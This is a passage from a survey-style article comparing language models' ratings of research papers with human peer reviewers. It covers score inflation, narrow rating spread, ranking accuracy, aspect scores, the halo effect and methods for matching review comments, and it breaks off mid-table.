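Most language models rate papers more generously than human reviewers and use a narrower range of scores. They rank papers better than these faults suggest, and the newest models may rank them as well as an additional human reviewer would. Each of these findings has exceptions, and results depend heavily on which papers a study samples and how it measures agreement.

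### Level

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison, with twelve models run on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Every model got the same instructions and the venue's own rating scale. The researchers subtracted the average human rating from the model's rating.

Most of the models rated papers too high. Llama-3.3-70B, released in December 2024, was too high by an average of 1.50 points at ICLR 2023, 1.81 at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 at NeurIPS 2022. It gave 97% of the ICLR 2025 papers an 8 or more, which is a clear accept on that scale. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was too low by an average of 0.45 points at ICLR 2023 and 0.54 at ICLR 2025. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was too low at all three conferences and never gave an ICLR 2025 paper an 8.

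In this comparison, ratings depended more on a model's developer than on its release date, so newer models aren't necessarily harsher. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, from May 2026, gave 86% of the ICLR 2025 papers an 8 or more, the same share as Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is about a year older.

The gaps probably understate how generous the models would be at a real conference, because three-quarters of the ICLR 2025 sample were accepted papers and models tend to overrate weak papers the most. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found this pattern when GPT-5-mini reviewed 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. For each possible rating, the prompt included an example paper that had received that rating from all its human reviewers. Even so, the model's average rating was 6.86, against 5.70 for the humans. It rated ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5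 2.48 points higher than the humans did, and those with an average of 7.5 0.34 points lower.

Any model that uses only part of the scale will show some of this pattern. A model that gave every paper a 6.86 would be 3.36 points too high on the weaker group and 0.64 too low on the stronger one. GPT-5-mini did rate the stronger group higher, but only by 1.2 points on average (about 7.2, compared with 6.0 for the weaker group), while the human averages differed by 4 points.

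Luck in the human ratings explains part of that difference. If two reviewers' ratings correlate at about 0.3, only around 60% of the variation in an average of three or four ratings reflects something other reviewers would also see. Even an ideal judge's ratings would therefore rise by about 2.4 points rather than 4.

Zhu and colleagues also report that 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers got a rating high enough for acceptance. This figure depends on a cutoff of 5.0, which is lenient because a 5 at ICLR 2023 meant just below the acceptance threshold. A stricter cutoff would exclude more of the rejected papers, but most would still pass, because GPT-5-mini gave only 18% of papers a 5 or less.

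Scores are similarly flat in reviews that people submitted to real conferences but that seem to be entirely model-written. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used a separate human reviewer's judgement of each paper's quality and found that these reviews gave substantially higher scores than human ones at every quality level. Their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution barely rose as the papers got better, and their overall ratings followed a similar trend.

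Generosity also varies by research area, but the two studies of this disagree on where it is greatest. Both found fairly small gaps in reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found large gaps in work on the social aspects of machine learning, whereas Li, Xiong and colleagues found smaller or mixed gaps in AI safety and fairness.

Some studies find that models rate papers too harshly. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025) tested three older models on 400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2024. On the ICLR papers, the average human rating was 5.70, compared with 4.38 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4.50 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt told the models to apply the conference's acceptance rate and to reject unsound papers outright, which may explain why these Gemini models were harsh while later ones were generous.

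### Spread

Guo provides the most recent evidence on how much of the rating scale models use. Twenty models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between February and November 2026 all reviewed the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions, eight each from the low, middle and high parts of the range of human ratings. A few models also reviewed a second batch of 119 submissions. Guo ran the reviews with web search off from 8 to 15 November 2026, after the human reviews came out but before ICLR had made any decisions, so no model could have known the decisions.

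Each model read the main text and filled in ICLR's form, which has four ratings: clear rejection, weak rejection, weak acceptance and clear acceptance. The prompt said that most submissions are not accepted and told the model not to inflate or deflate its scores.

The models gave one of the two middle ratings in 473 of their 475 reviews (99.6%), compared with 60 of 72 reviews (83%) by human reviewers of the same papers. The main difference is that the models almost never give clear rejections, which make up 19% of all initial ICLR 2027 ratings, compared with 1.5% for clear acceptances.

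Many models gave almost every paper the same rating. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a weak rejection to 23 of the 24 papers. Their ratings were hardly higher for papers that had won awards at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. Each model reviewed 20 award-winning papers that it did not recognise, and 34 of the 40 reviews recommended rejection.

Some models bunch their ratings in the middle of the scale, but *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of reviewing behaviour, reports that the models it tested gave too few ratings from 3 to 6, where most human ratings fall. DeepSeek's ratings clustered at 2 and 8. GPT-5's ratings were much closer to the human distribution, and those of OpenReviewer, the small model trained on real reviews, were the closest.

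Instructions can also widen the spread of a model's ratings. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026), ratings were severely bunched when the model had no reviewer guidelines and spread out when it had the official NeurIPS guidelines.

The spread of a model's ratings doesn't show how well it judges papers. A program that drew ratings at random from past human reviews would match the human distribution almost perfectly, while a model that used only 2 and 8 could still be useful if it gave every 8 to a paper that deserved it.

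### Why a percentile helps

The percentile estimates that Guo collected after each review varied much more than the ratings. For each of twelve models, a single percentile cutoff separated the papers it rated 3 from those it rated 2, without exception. GPT-6.1 Sol's cutoff was at about the 60th percentile, so a paper it placed at the 20th percentile and one it placed at the 58th would both get a 2.

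When a model uses only two ratings, its AUC depends on just two shares:

AUC = ½ + ½ (share of accepted papers with the higher rating − share of rejected papers with it)

If hardly any paper gets the higher rating, both shares are close to zero and the AUC is close to 0.5, however well the model can tell papers apart. This explains why GPT-6.1 Sol's AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.66 in the previous section. On the same decided ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-6 Astra's AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.72. Gemini 4 Argon's rose less, from 0.84 to 0.92, because its ratings already separated the papers well.

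A model doesn't seem to need to write a review before rating a paper. Guo also asked four models for a percentile in a new session, giving them only the paper. Agreement with human reviewers rose for one model and fell for the other three, but all the differences were within the margin of error.

Percentiles can separate papers only if the model rated them differently. GPT-6.1 Sol's median percentile was 56.5 for both the award papers and the 24 ordinary submissions. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 59 and 58. Gemini 4 Argon separated the two groups, with medians of 77 and 58.

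### Ranking

Guo used the percentiles in the matched test from the previous section, in which a model and one human reviewer both try to predict the average rating of the paper's other two reviewers. These are the results for the second batch:

| Model | Papers | Model's rank correlation | Single human's | Difference (95% interval) | Difference with percentiles grouped into four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
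| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 | +0.21 (−0.01 to +0.42) | +0.22 (+0.02 to +0.42) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 | +0.17 (−0.04 to +0.37) | +0.18 (−0.03 to +0.38) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 | +0.17 (−0.04 to +0.36) | +0.20 (0.00 to +0.39) |

(The differences are medians over repeated random picks of the single human, so they don't always equal the gap between the two columns.)

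All three models did better than the single human, but only one of the six intervals clearly excludes zero. The three results also aren't independent, because they come from largely the same papers and the same human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5's 99 papers are a subset of the 119, and leaving out the other 20 raised the single human's figure from 0.14 to 0.23, which gives an idea of the noise.

On the 24 papers that all twenty models reviewed, 16 of the models did better than the single human, with a median advantage of 0.10. Current models probably rank papers at least about as well as one reviewer, though that is a low standard. Guo has preregistered a stricter test, which includes 1,000 randomly drawn submissions and will compare how well the models' percentiles and a single human's initial rating predict the ICLR 2027 decisions.

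Earlier results are broadly similar. Guo cites Jiang and Ng's finding that their AI reviewer's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with a human reviewer's at ICLR 2025, against 0.41 between two humans. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares individual ratings on 60 ICLR 2026 papers, before any discussion. The correlation with a human reviewer was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between two humans it was 0.14 on these papers and 0.18 across the whole conference.

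The two models' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.49. Human reviewers therefore don't share much of what the models have in common, and a second model would probably add less new information than a second person.

### Accepted papers, rejected papers and orals

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared language models' ratings with ICLR's decisions on 300 papers submitted in 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as orals, which are talks reserved for a small number of the best papers. They matched the three groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision from the PDFs. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper using ICLR's 2026 rating scale.

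| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave significantly higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but none distinguished posters from orals. Gemini's ratings were too high in every group, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. The other two models' ratings were close to the human reviewers' for rejected papers and posters but lower for orals.

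The human reviewers had an advantage in this comparison because area chairs saw the reviewers' ratings when choosing the orals. A new human reviewer might not have separated the groups either, since the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 hardly agreed on which papers deserved talks or spotlights. The models could also give only six ratings, and never used 0 or 10, while an average of several reviewers' ratings can take many values in between.

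Bonifazi and colleagues found a weaker signal in the older models. In 15 of 24 tests, the models' ratings did not differ significantly between accepted and rejected papers. But each test compared only 25 accepted papers with 25 rejected ones, too few to detect a modest difference reliably. Dividing each test statistic by 625, the number of possible pairs, converts it to an AUC. The average AUC is about 0.60 for the models' ratings and 0.87 for the human ratings, so the models' ratings did distinguish somewhat between accepted and rejected papers.

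### An alignment score above the human baseline

In *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), one model seems to outperform human reviewers at matching other reviewers' ratings. The study used 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. For each paper, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues held out one human reviewer, averaged the others' ratings, and used the closeness score to measure how near the held-out reviewer and each model came to that average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, the human reviewers 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

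Ratings near the middle of the scale tend to score well on closeness, so the results should be compared with how well a constant rating would have done. Macharla Vasu and colleagues don't report this, but one way to estimate it is from Bonifazi and colleagues' ICLR sample, where the average human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.33 points. If these averages roughly follow a bell curve, a constant rating at their mean would differ from them by about 1.06 points on average. On a scale from 1 to 10, this gives a closeness of 0.88.

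That sample comes from earlier years, so the second estimate starts from the human score of 0.835 instead. Suppose that each paper has four reviewers and that any two of them have a correlation of r. Then, approximately:

(distance of a constant) / (distance of the held-out reviewer) = √[(1 + 2r) / (4(1 − r))]

The held-out reviewer's distance was 0.165 of the scale. If r is between 0.18 and 0.30, the constant's distance is between 0.11 and 0.12, so its closeness is between 0.88 and 0.89.

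Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore came about as close to the human reviewers as a program that gave every paper the same mid-scale rating would have. The ranking of the three models may also depend more on how harshly they rate than on how well they judge papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came closest to the human reviewers, gave an average rating of 4.68, between GPT-5.5's 3.55 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 5.29.

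The same study has better evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 can tell papers apart. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.71 against the actual decisions, where a constant rating would get 0.5. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also converted the ratings into probabilities of acceptance and computed their Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.215, a small improvement on the 0.250 from always predicting 50%.

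### How much of the decision is in the paper

If decisions are partly luck, no reader of the paper can predict them perfectly. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) tested how well decisions can be predicted from the paper alone. They trained models on accept and reject decisions, without any reviews or ratings. Their ICLR data contain 25,000 anonymised submissions, half accepted and half rejected, and they tested on papers from 2025 and 2026.

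Konan and colleagues estimated the ceiling on accuracy from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. A paper's chance of acceptance by a randomly chosen committee, p, averaged about 0.26. Two committees disagree about a paper with probability 2p(1 − p), which averaged about 0.23, so the average of p² is 0.26 − 0.23/2 = 0.145. They fitted a beta distribution to the averages of p and p² and calculated that a predictor given every paper's p would be right 80.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

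They treat this as a loose reference point because it comes from one experiment at another conference. The true ceiling may be slightly lower, since the 23% counts some withdrawn papers as agreement.

| Predictor | Accuracy on ICLR papers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0.50 |
| Simple features such as length and references | 61.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5, from page images | 63.4% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from page images | 65.1% | 0.69 |
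| Gemini 3 Flash, from page images | 65.6% | 0.67 |
| PaperScorer, from text | 66.0% | 0.72 |
| PaperScorer, from page images | 68.3% | 0.74 |
| Estimated ceiling | 80.2% | – |

PaperScorer closes about 60% of the gap between guessing and the estimated ceiling. Simple features, which require no understanding of the research, close more than a third of it, and paper length is the strongest of them. Some of their predictive power may come from the review process, because the ICLR files are the latest versions from the rebuttal period and can include material that authors added in response to reviewers.

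A paper's appearance also seems to matter. When Konan and colleagues shrank each paper into a single image, the share of the text the underlying model could read fell from about 80% to 30%, but accuracy fell by only 2.2 points.

The general-purpose models were again better at ranking papers than at deciding which to accept. GPT-5.5 accepted 74% of the papers when it read page images, 50% when it read text, and only 10% when it worked as a coding agent that could look through the paper's files. Its AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 in all three setups.

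Accuracy varied widely with a paper's human rating. Every model was close to chance on papers with middling ratings, which are the ones where a conference most needs help. The general-purpose models could recognise the lowest-rated papers but not the highest-rated ones, which fits their failure to separate orals from posters and the GPT models' treatment of award papers. PaperScorer did well on both groups, so papers do seem to contain some sign of what reviewers will rate highly.

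A balanced test set also makes the predictor look more useful than it would be at a conference. At ICLR's actual acceptance rate, PaperScorer's rejections would be right 82% of the time, but its acceptances only 47%.

### Why the results conflict

Claude Opus 4.6 looks well calibrated in one study and far too generous in another. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found no significant difference between its ratings and those of human reviewers on rejected papers and posters. In Guo's study, it recommended acceptance for 82% of the 24 main papers, while 31% of the human reviews recommended acceptance.

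A modest change in percentile ratings can produce a large change in accept/reject recommendations. In Guo's data, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting any paper that it placed above about the 42nd percentile. Its median percentile rose from 35 for a set of ICLR 2026 papers, below that cutoff, to 55 for the ICLR 2027 papers, above it. It recommended accepting only 28% of the 2026 papers that it did not claim to recognise.

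Sampling papers by outcome affects the correlations. When a sample mixes accepted and rejected papers, a model can get a respectable correlation just by telling the two groups apart, which is easy. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.46 with human reviews for a system called LLM-Review on NeurIPS 2024 papers. When accepted and rejected papers were analyzed separately, the correlation was only 0.22 in one group and 0.38 in the other.

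The task is even easier when a study selects very good and very bad papers. Gemini 4 Argon's AUC of 0.92 comes from at most 40 papers, which Guo drew partly from orals and from rejected papers with very low ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.69 comes from a much larger test set that Konan and colleagues did not select by rating. Argon is also the newer model, so the sampling may not explain the whole difference.

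Sometimes two numbers look different only because they measure different things. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.26 is with one human reviewer at a time. If each paper has four reviewers and any two of them have a correlation of 0.14, the same model would have a correlation of about 0.44 with their average:

0.26 / √[(1 + 3 × 0.14) / 4] ≈ 0.44

That is slightly higher than GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.37 to 0.40 with average ratings in Konan and colleagues' test, although 0.26 looks much lower.

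Agreement with human ratings depends on the model, even when everything else is the same. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) tested a GPT, a Llama and a Qwen model on the same 50 ICLR papers. The rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.60 for one model and −0.02 for another.

Model generation also explains some of the conflict. The older models that Bonifazi and colleagues tested had an average AUC of about 0.60, while several models from 2026 reach about 0.7 on larger samples. But progress within 2026 is hard to see. On Guo's 24 main papers, the rank correlation with the human average was 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February), 0.43 for Claude Opus 5.5 (September) and 0.25 for Claude Fable 5.2 (November). With so few papers, these differences could easily be due to chance.

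## Agreement on scores for separate aspects

Review forms ask for separate scores on soundness, presentation and so on because an overall rating doesn't explain what is good or bad about a paper. A model that fills in three such scores may have judged each aspect separately or based all three scores on one general impression. In the second case, the aspect scores add almost nothing to the overall rating, and a study that uses ten of them has little more evidence than a study that uses one. Models reproduce human aspect scores to some extent, mainly for things that a reader can check in the text, but there is much less evidence that they judge each aspect separately.

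### Soundness, presentation and contribution at ICLR

Qin and colleagues compared four models on the overall ratings of 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions, but their results for separate aspects cover only DeepSeek-V3.2. Reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) and their own confidence from 1 to 5. These are the results for the most basic of the ten prompts:

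| Score | Mean signed difference | MAE | Rank correlation | Model–human distance ÷ human–human distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness (1–4) | +0.56 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.11 |
| Presentation (1–4) | +0.42 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Contribution (1–4) | +0.69 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| Overall rating (1–10) | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| Confidence (1–5) | +0.36 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

In the last column, DeepSeek agreed with the reviewers on presentation as closely as they agreed with one another, and on confidence it agreed even more closely. But its confidence scores were unrelated to theirs. Human reviewers' confidence at ICLR 2024 and 2025 averaged about 3.7, according to *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, so DeepSeek probably gave nearly every paper a 4, which is the constant-score problem in real data.

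The scores for the three aspects have the same problem, though it is milder. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* also reports the standard deviation of individual human scores, which is 0.70 for soundness and contribution and 0.76 for presentation. If each paper has four reviewers whose scores correlate with one another at about 0.3, a program that gave every paper the average score would have an MAE of roughly 0.4 on each aspect. With the basic prompt, DeepSeek did worse than this on all three aspects. The best of the ten prompts for each aspect only roughly matched it, with MAEs of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.41.

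The rank correlations are better evidence that DeepSeek's scores reflect real differences between papers. They are lower than the correlation for the overall rating, but the model is not necessarily worse at scoring aspects, because a four-point scale produces more ties and human reviewers' aspect scores may be noisier than their overall ratings.

DeepSeek overrated contribution the most, scoring it above the human average for 90% of papers. A more neutral prompt reduced the excess to 0.23 points for soundness and 0.20 for presentation, but contribution scores were still 0.72 points too high. This may be because authors use the paper to argue that their work is important, and a model given only the paper has little other information for judging that claim.

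Newer models can give harsh scores for soundness. The ICLR 2027 form that Guo used has three sub-scores, each from 1 to 3, for presentation, informativeness and soundness. A soundness score of 1 means the reviewer has significant concerns that don't look easy to fix, and a 3 means no significant concerns. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave a 1 in 22% to 24% of their reviews and never gave a 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave a 1 in 7% to 8% of theirs.

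The two GPT models gave nearly every paper an overall rating of 2, but their soundness scores differed between papers. We can't tell from these shares alone whether the papers they marked down were less sound. Every review with a soundness score of 1 also had an overall rating of 1 or 2. The models may have taken serious flaws into account in the overall rating, or a poor impression of the paper may have lowered both scores.

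### Research areas and the limits of one correction

Qin and colleagues tried to correct for generosity in the overall ratings of all four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), using the stretch-and-shift formula a′ = s·a + b from the section on measuring agreement.

Suppose a model's ratings have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the human averages have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Then s is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5, and b is 5.0 − 1.5 × 6.5 = −4.75. A model rating of 7 is corrected to 5.75, and a 6 becomes 4.25. The correction keeps the papers in the same order and makes the average gap between model and human ratings zero across all papers, though the average gap within a single research area may not be zero.

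After this correction, all four models were within 0.11 points of the human average on generative models and on reinforcement learning. But they rated papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points too low, though they ranked them relatively accurately. They rated papers on the societal and ethical aspects of AI too high and ranked them less accurately. Zhu and colleagues also found large gaps in that area. Human reviewers agreed less about these papers too, with an ICC(1,k) of 0.60 compared with 0.73 for generative models, so disagreement among reviewers accounts for part of the less accurate ranking.

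Mathematics may partly explain the low ratings in learning theory. Papers in that area had an average of 27 formulas in the main text, compared with 9 in multimodal representation learning. Across all areas, the models rated the third of papers with the most formulas 0.10 to 0.29 points lower, relative to human ratings, than the third with the fewest, after adjustment for research area and other differences. The models read text that a program had extracted from PDFs, which can garble formulas, so the proofs they rated may have been damaged.

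A conference that applied one correction to every paper would disadvantage theory papers. It could fit a separate correction for each area, but this comparison included only 200 learning theory papers, and smaller areas would have even fewer. Each aspect would also need its own correction, because DeepSeek overrated contribution much more than presentation.

### Conference abstracts and student writing

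Studies outside machine learning have compared more aspects. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) used 160 abstracts from a research retreat at a children's hospital in Ohio. Fourteen senior researchers divided the abstracts so that two scored each one, and three models scored all of them. The form had seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and the study used their average as an eighth score.

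Agreement is given as ICC(1,k) in the first three columns below and as a similar coefficient for the average of several raters in the last:

| Criterion | ChatGPT-5 and two people | Gemini 3 Pro and two people | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two people | The three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Clarity | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Research objective | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
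| Overall impression | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Engagement | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Applicability beyond the field | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Average of the seven | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Agreement was highest on whether the abstract described its results clearly and lowest on how widely the work would apply. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are weaker on subjective criteria. The agreement figures are higher than they would be for two single raters, because they describe the average of three raters. Claude's 0.55 for the average of the seven criteria corresponds to about 0.29 between two single raters, and ChatGPT's 0.23 for applicability corresponds to about 0.09.

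The first three columns also include the agreement between the two people, so a low value for impact could mean that the model disagreed with both of them or that they disagreed with each other. But the people were the same in all three columns, so Gemini's 0.04 for impact, compared with Claude's 0.31, must come from Gemini's own scores.

The last column does not have this ambiguity. The models agreed well with one another about impact, so they were not scoring it at random. They seem to share an idea of what an important abstract looks like, which the human reviewers only partly shared.

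Wang and colleagues found the same division in their study of 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. Experienced language teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3 70B scored the texts from 1 to 10 on nine criteria. Two teachers almost always agreed with each other more than a teacher agreed with a model. In virtually every case, two models also agreed with each other more than a teacher agreed with a model, and this gap was larger. A second model is therefore a poor check on the first, both for separate aspects and for overall ratings.

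In this study, the models' scores were closest to the human ones for choice of sources, citation, grammar and academic vocabulary, and further away for structure and the flow of ideas. The use of connecting words was an exception to the pattern of closer agreement on checkable aspects than on subjective ones. It is among the easiest aspects of writing to check, but the models' scores for it were consistently more than a point away from the human ones.

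These texts had never been public and predated ChatGPT, so the models could not have memorized the scores. But grading a student's literature review differs from judging whether research is new or correct, and the three models are now old.

### The halo effect

Teachers who think an essay is good overall may give it a high mark for grammar without looking closely at the grammar. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, in which one impression affects the scores for every aspect. In peer review, an exciting result might raise the score for clarity, or a clumsy introduction might lower the score for soundness.

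Scores for different aspects of a paper can be expected to correlate strongly even when a reviewer judges each aspect independently. Good papers tend to be good in several ways, because careful researchers often write carefully as well. A strong correlation is therefore not enough to show a halo effect.

Having several reviewers per paper makes it possible to separate the two explanations. Suppose that a share G of the variation in every aspect score comes from the general quality of the paper, which all reviewers see, and a share I comes from one reviewer's general impression of it. Then, roughly:

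correlation between two aspects, same reviewer = G + I

correlation between two aspects, different reviewers = G

If soundness and contribution scores have a correlation of 0.55 when they come from the same reviewer and 0.20 when they come from different reviewers, then the difference, I, is 0.35. A halo effect could explain at most that much of the correlation. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a reviewer who alone spots a fatal error has good reason to lower both scores.

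The equivalent check for a model is whether its soundness scores match human soundness scores better than they match human contribution scores. If they match both equally well, the model's separate scores may reflect a single overall impression. Correlations that compare soundness only with soundness, like those for DeepSeek above, can't distinguish these cases.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in essay scoring. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five criteria. Each model's scores for different criteria had an average raw correlation of between 0.48 and 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the human scores. To remove the part of the correlation that comes from essay quality, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of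 the criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a rater scores many essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, the residuals are correlated and a halo is likely.

The average correlation between residuals was 0.26 for the models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For comparison, trained human raters of two sets of English school essays had correlations close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the models seemed to show at least as strong a halo effect as people.

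This result reversed when eleven models scored the same English essays as the human raters and all of them were analysed with one statistical model. On the first set of essays, the median for the models was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the idea for the second comparison came after the first result.

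The human scores were the same in both analyses, but their apparent halo rose from 0.00–0.26 in the first to 0.36–0.59 in the second. This is probably because eleven models outnumbered two people, so the estimated quality of each essay mostly reflected the models' scores. A person who rated an essay higher overall than the models did would score it above the prediction on every criterion, which looks like a halo. The second analysis may therefore overstate the human halo, and the first may have understated it.

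There is clearer evidence for a remedy, which is to score each criterion in a separate request. When six of the cheaper models did this, the median correlation between residuals fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. Wang and colleagues also found that agreement with people was generally a little higher when each criterion had its own prompt. This takes one request per aspect instead of one per paper.

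Tan and colleagues' ten-aspect scheme instead asks for all ten scores at once and puts the overall score at the top of the answer template. A model that has just given the whole paper a 4 may well make the aspect scores match it.

### When aspect scores have to be inferred from text

All the human scores so far in this section came from people who entered a score for each criterion. In Tan and colleagues' scheme, a model instead derives the human scores from written reviews, which loses information in several ways.

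The biggest loss of information comes from opinions that people don't write down. In the study by Wang and colleagues, scores were compulsory but comments were optional. One assessor scored all 141 texts but commented on only 24% of the scores. A model working from the comments would have had no evidence for the other 76%. The assessors also tended to write more about technical matters such as grammar and citation, so the missing opinions were not a random sample. Tan and colleagues' scheme gives a neutral 0.50 to every aspect that a reviewer doesn't mention, which treats the reviewer as indifferent when they may have been satisfied.

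The amount of criticism is also a weak guide to the score. For the three main assessors, the correlation between a score and the number of problems in the comment ranged from −0.17 to −0.47. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) compared how often reviewers at ICLR and NeurIPS mentioned each aspect with the overall scores they gave, and found only a very slight positive correlation for originality, though a mention of originality may be praise or criticism.

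Even a full critique may not show how much weight the reviewer gave each point. Guo tested this with model-written reviews by removing every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection, then asking the model that wrote each review to rate the paper again from the remaining text. Claude Opus 4.6 originally recommended accepting 65% of 79 papers, but only 28% when it saw just its own critiques.

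Part of the problem was that the model no longer had the paper. Guo also tried showing it the paper again for 22 of the papers. On those, the share was 82% in the original reviews, 36% from the critique alone and 64% from the critique and paper together. Tan and colleagues' extraction also works without the paper. Guo measured overall ratings rather than scores for separate aspects, and human critiques may differ from a model's. But Guo cites a similar finding by Louis and colleagues for human reviews, where the scores implied by the text differed from those the reviewers gave.

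The inferred score also depends on which model reads the text. Given the same critiques, again without the papers, Claude Opus 5.5 recommended acceptance 14 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing the extraction model could therefore change the scores attributed to human reviewers even if their reviews stayed the same.

Random errors in the inferred scores make agreement look worse than it is. If the inferred scores correlate at 0.7 with the reviewers' actual opinions, a true correlation of 0.50 between model and reviewers will appear as about 0.35 (0.50 × 0.7). Errors that aren't random can make agreement look better than it is. When the same model scores the paper and interprets the reviews, its biases affect both sets of scores and may make them more alike.

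Extracting scores from a review's text can even introduce a halo effect. A model that fills in ten fields at once from a harsh review may lower the score for clarity because the reviewer was angry about the experiments. The reviewer would then wrongly appear to have judged every aspect by one overall impression.

Researchers could measure most of these errors with existing data. ICLR reviewers in 2024 and 2025 wrote a review and also scored soundness, presentation and contribution. A model could infer those three scores from the review text alone. Comparing its scores with the reviewers' own would show how far to trust the model on aspects that reviewers did not score.

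## Agreement on reasons

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score for unrelated reasons. In the earlier example of a training schedule for neural networks, two reviews each scored 0.25 for novelty, one because the idea seemed a small tweak and the other because citations were missing. The authors could quickly add citations, but they could not fix the first problem. If a model also gave the paper 0.25, every measure of score agreement would count this as a match with both reviewers, even if the model's reason differed from both of theirs.

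Overall ratings hide even more, because strengths and weaknesses offset each other. A 5 can mean a good idea with poor experiments or a dull idea with careful ones. Researchers therefore compare the reasons themselves, in three main ways:

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching comments | Two reviews of the same paper | A model lists the criticisms in each review and pairs those that make the same point | Share of one list that also appears in the other | Pairing comments that only share a subject |
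| Topic labels | The comments from each review | A person or model gives each comment a label, such as novelty or clarity | Share of comments on each topic | Counting different criticisms as the same because they have the same label |
| Reason codes | The paper for the model, the written review for the human | A model picks one reason per aspect from a fixed list | Share of papers with the same code | Forcing two reasons, or one that is not on the list, into a single code |

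### Matching individual comments

The first large comparison of this kind was by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*. They used 3,096 papers from 15 journals of the Nature family and 1,709 papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it had not seen the reviews. The comparison had four steps:

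1. GPT-4 read the first 6,500 tokens (word fragments) of each paper and wrote a review. This was enough for the whole of an average ICLR paper but only about half of an average Nature-family one.
2. GPT-4 extracted a list of criticisms from its own review and from each human review.
3. GPT-4 paired criticisms that made the same point and rated their similarity from 5 to 10. Liang and colleagues kept only pairs rated 7 or more, because people did not always accept the weaker ones.
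4. They calculated the *hit rate*, the share of comments in list A that match a comment in list B:

hit rate = |A ∩ B| / |A|

For the human-human baseline, A was one reviewer's list of comments and B was another's. A long list could distort the comparison, so the study cut A to the number of comments that GPT-4 had made on the same paper.

| Share of comments with a match | Nature family | ICLR |
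|---|---|---|
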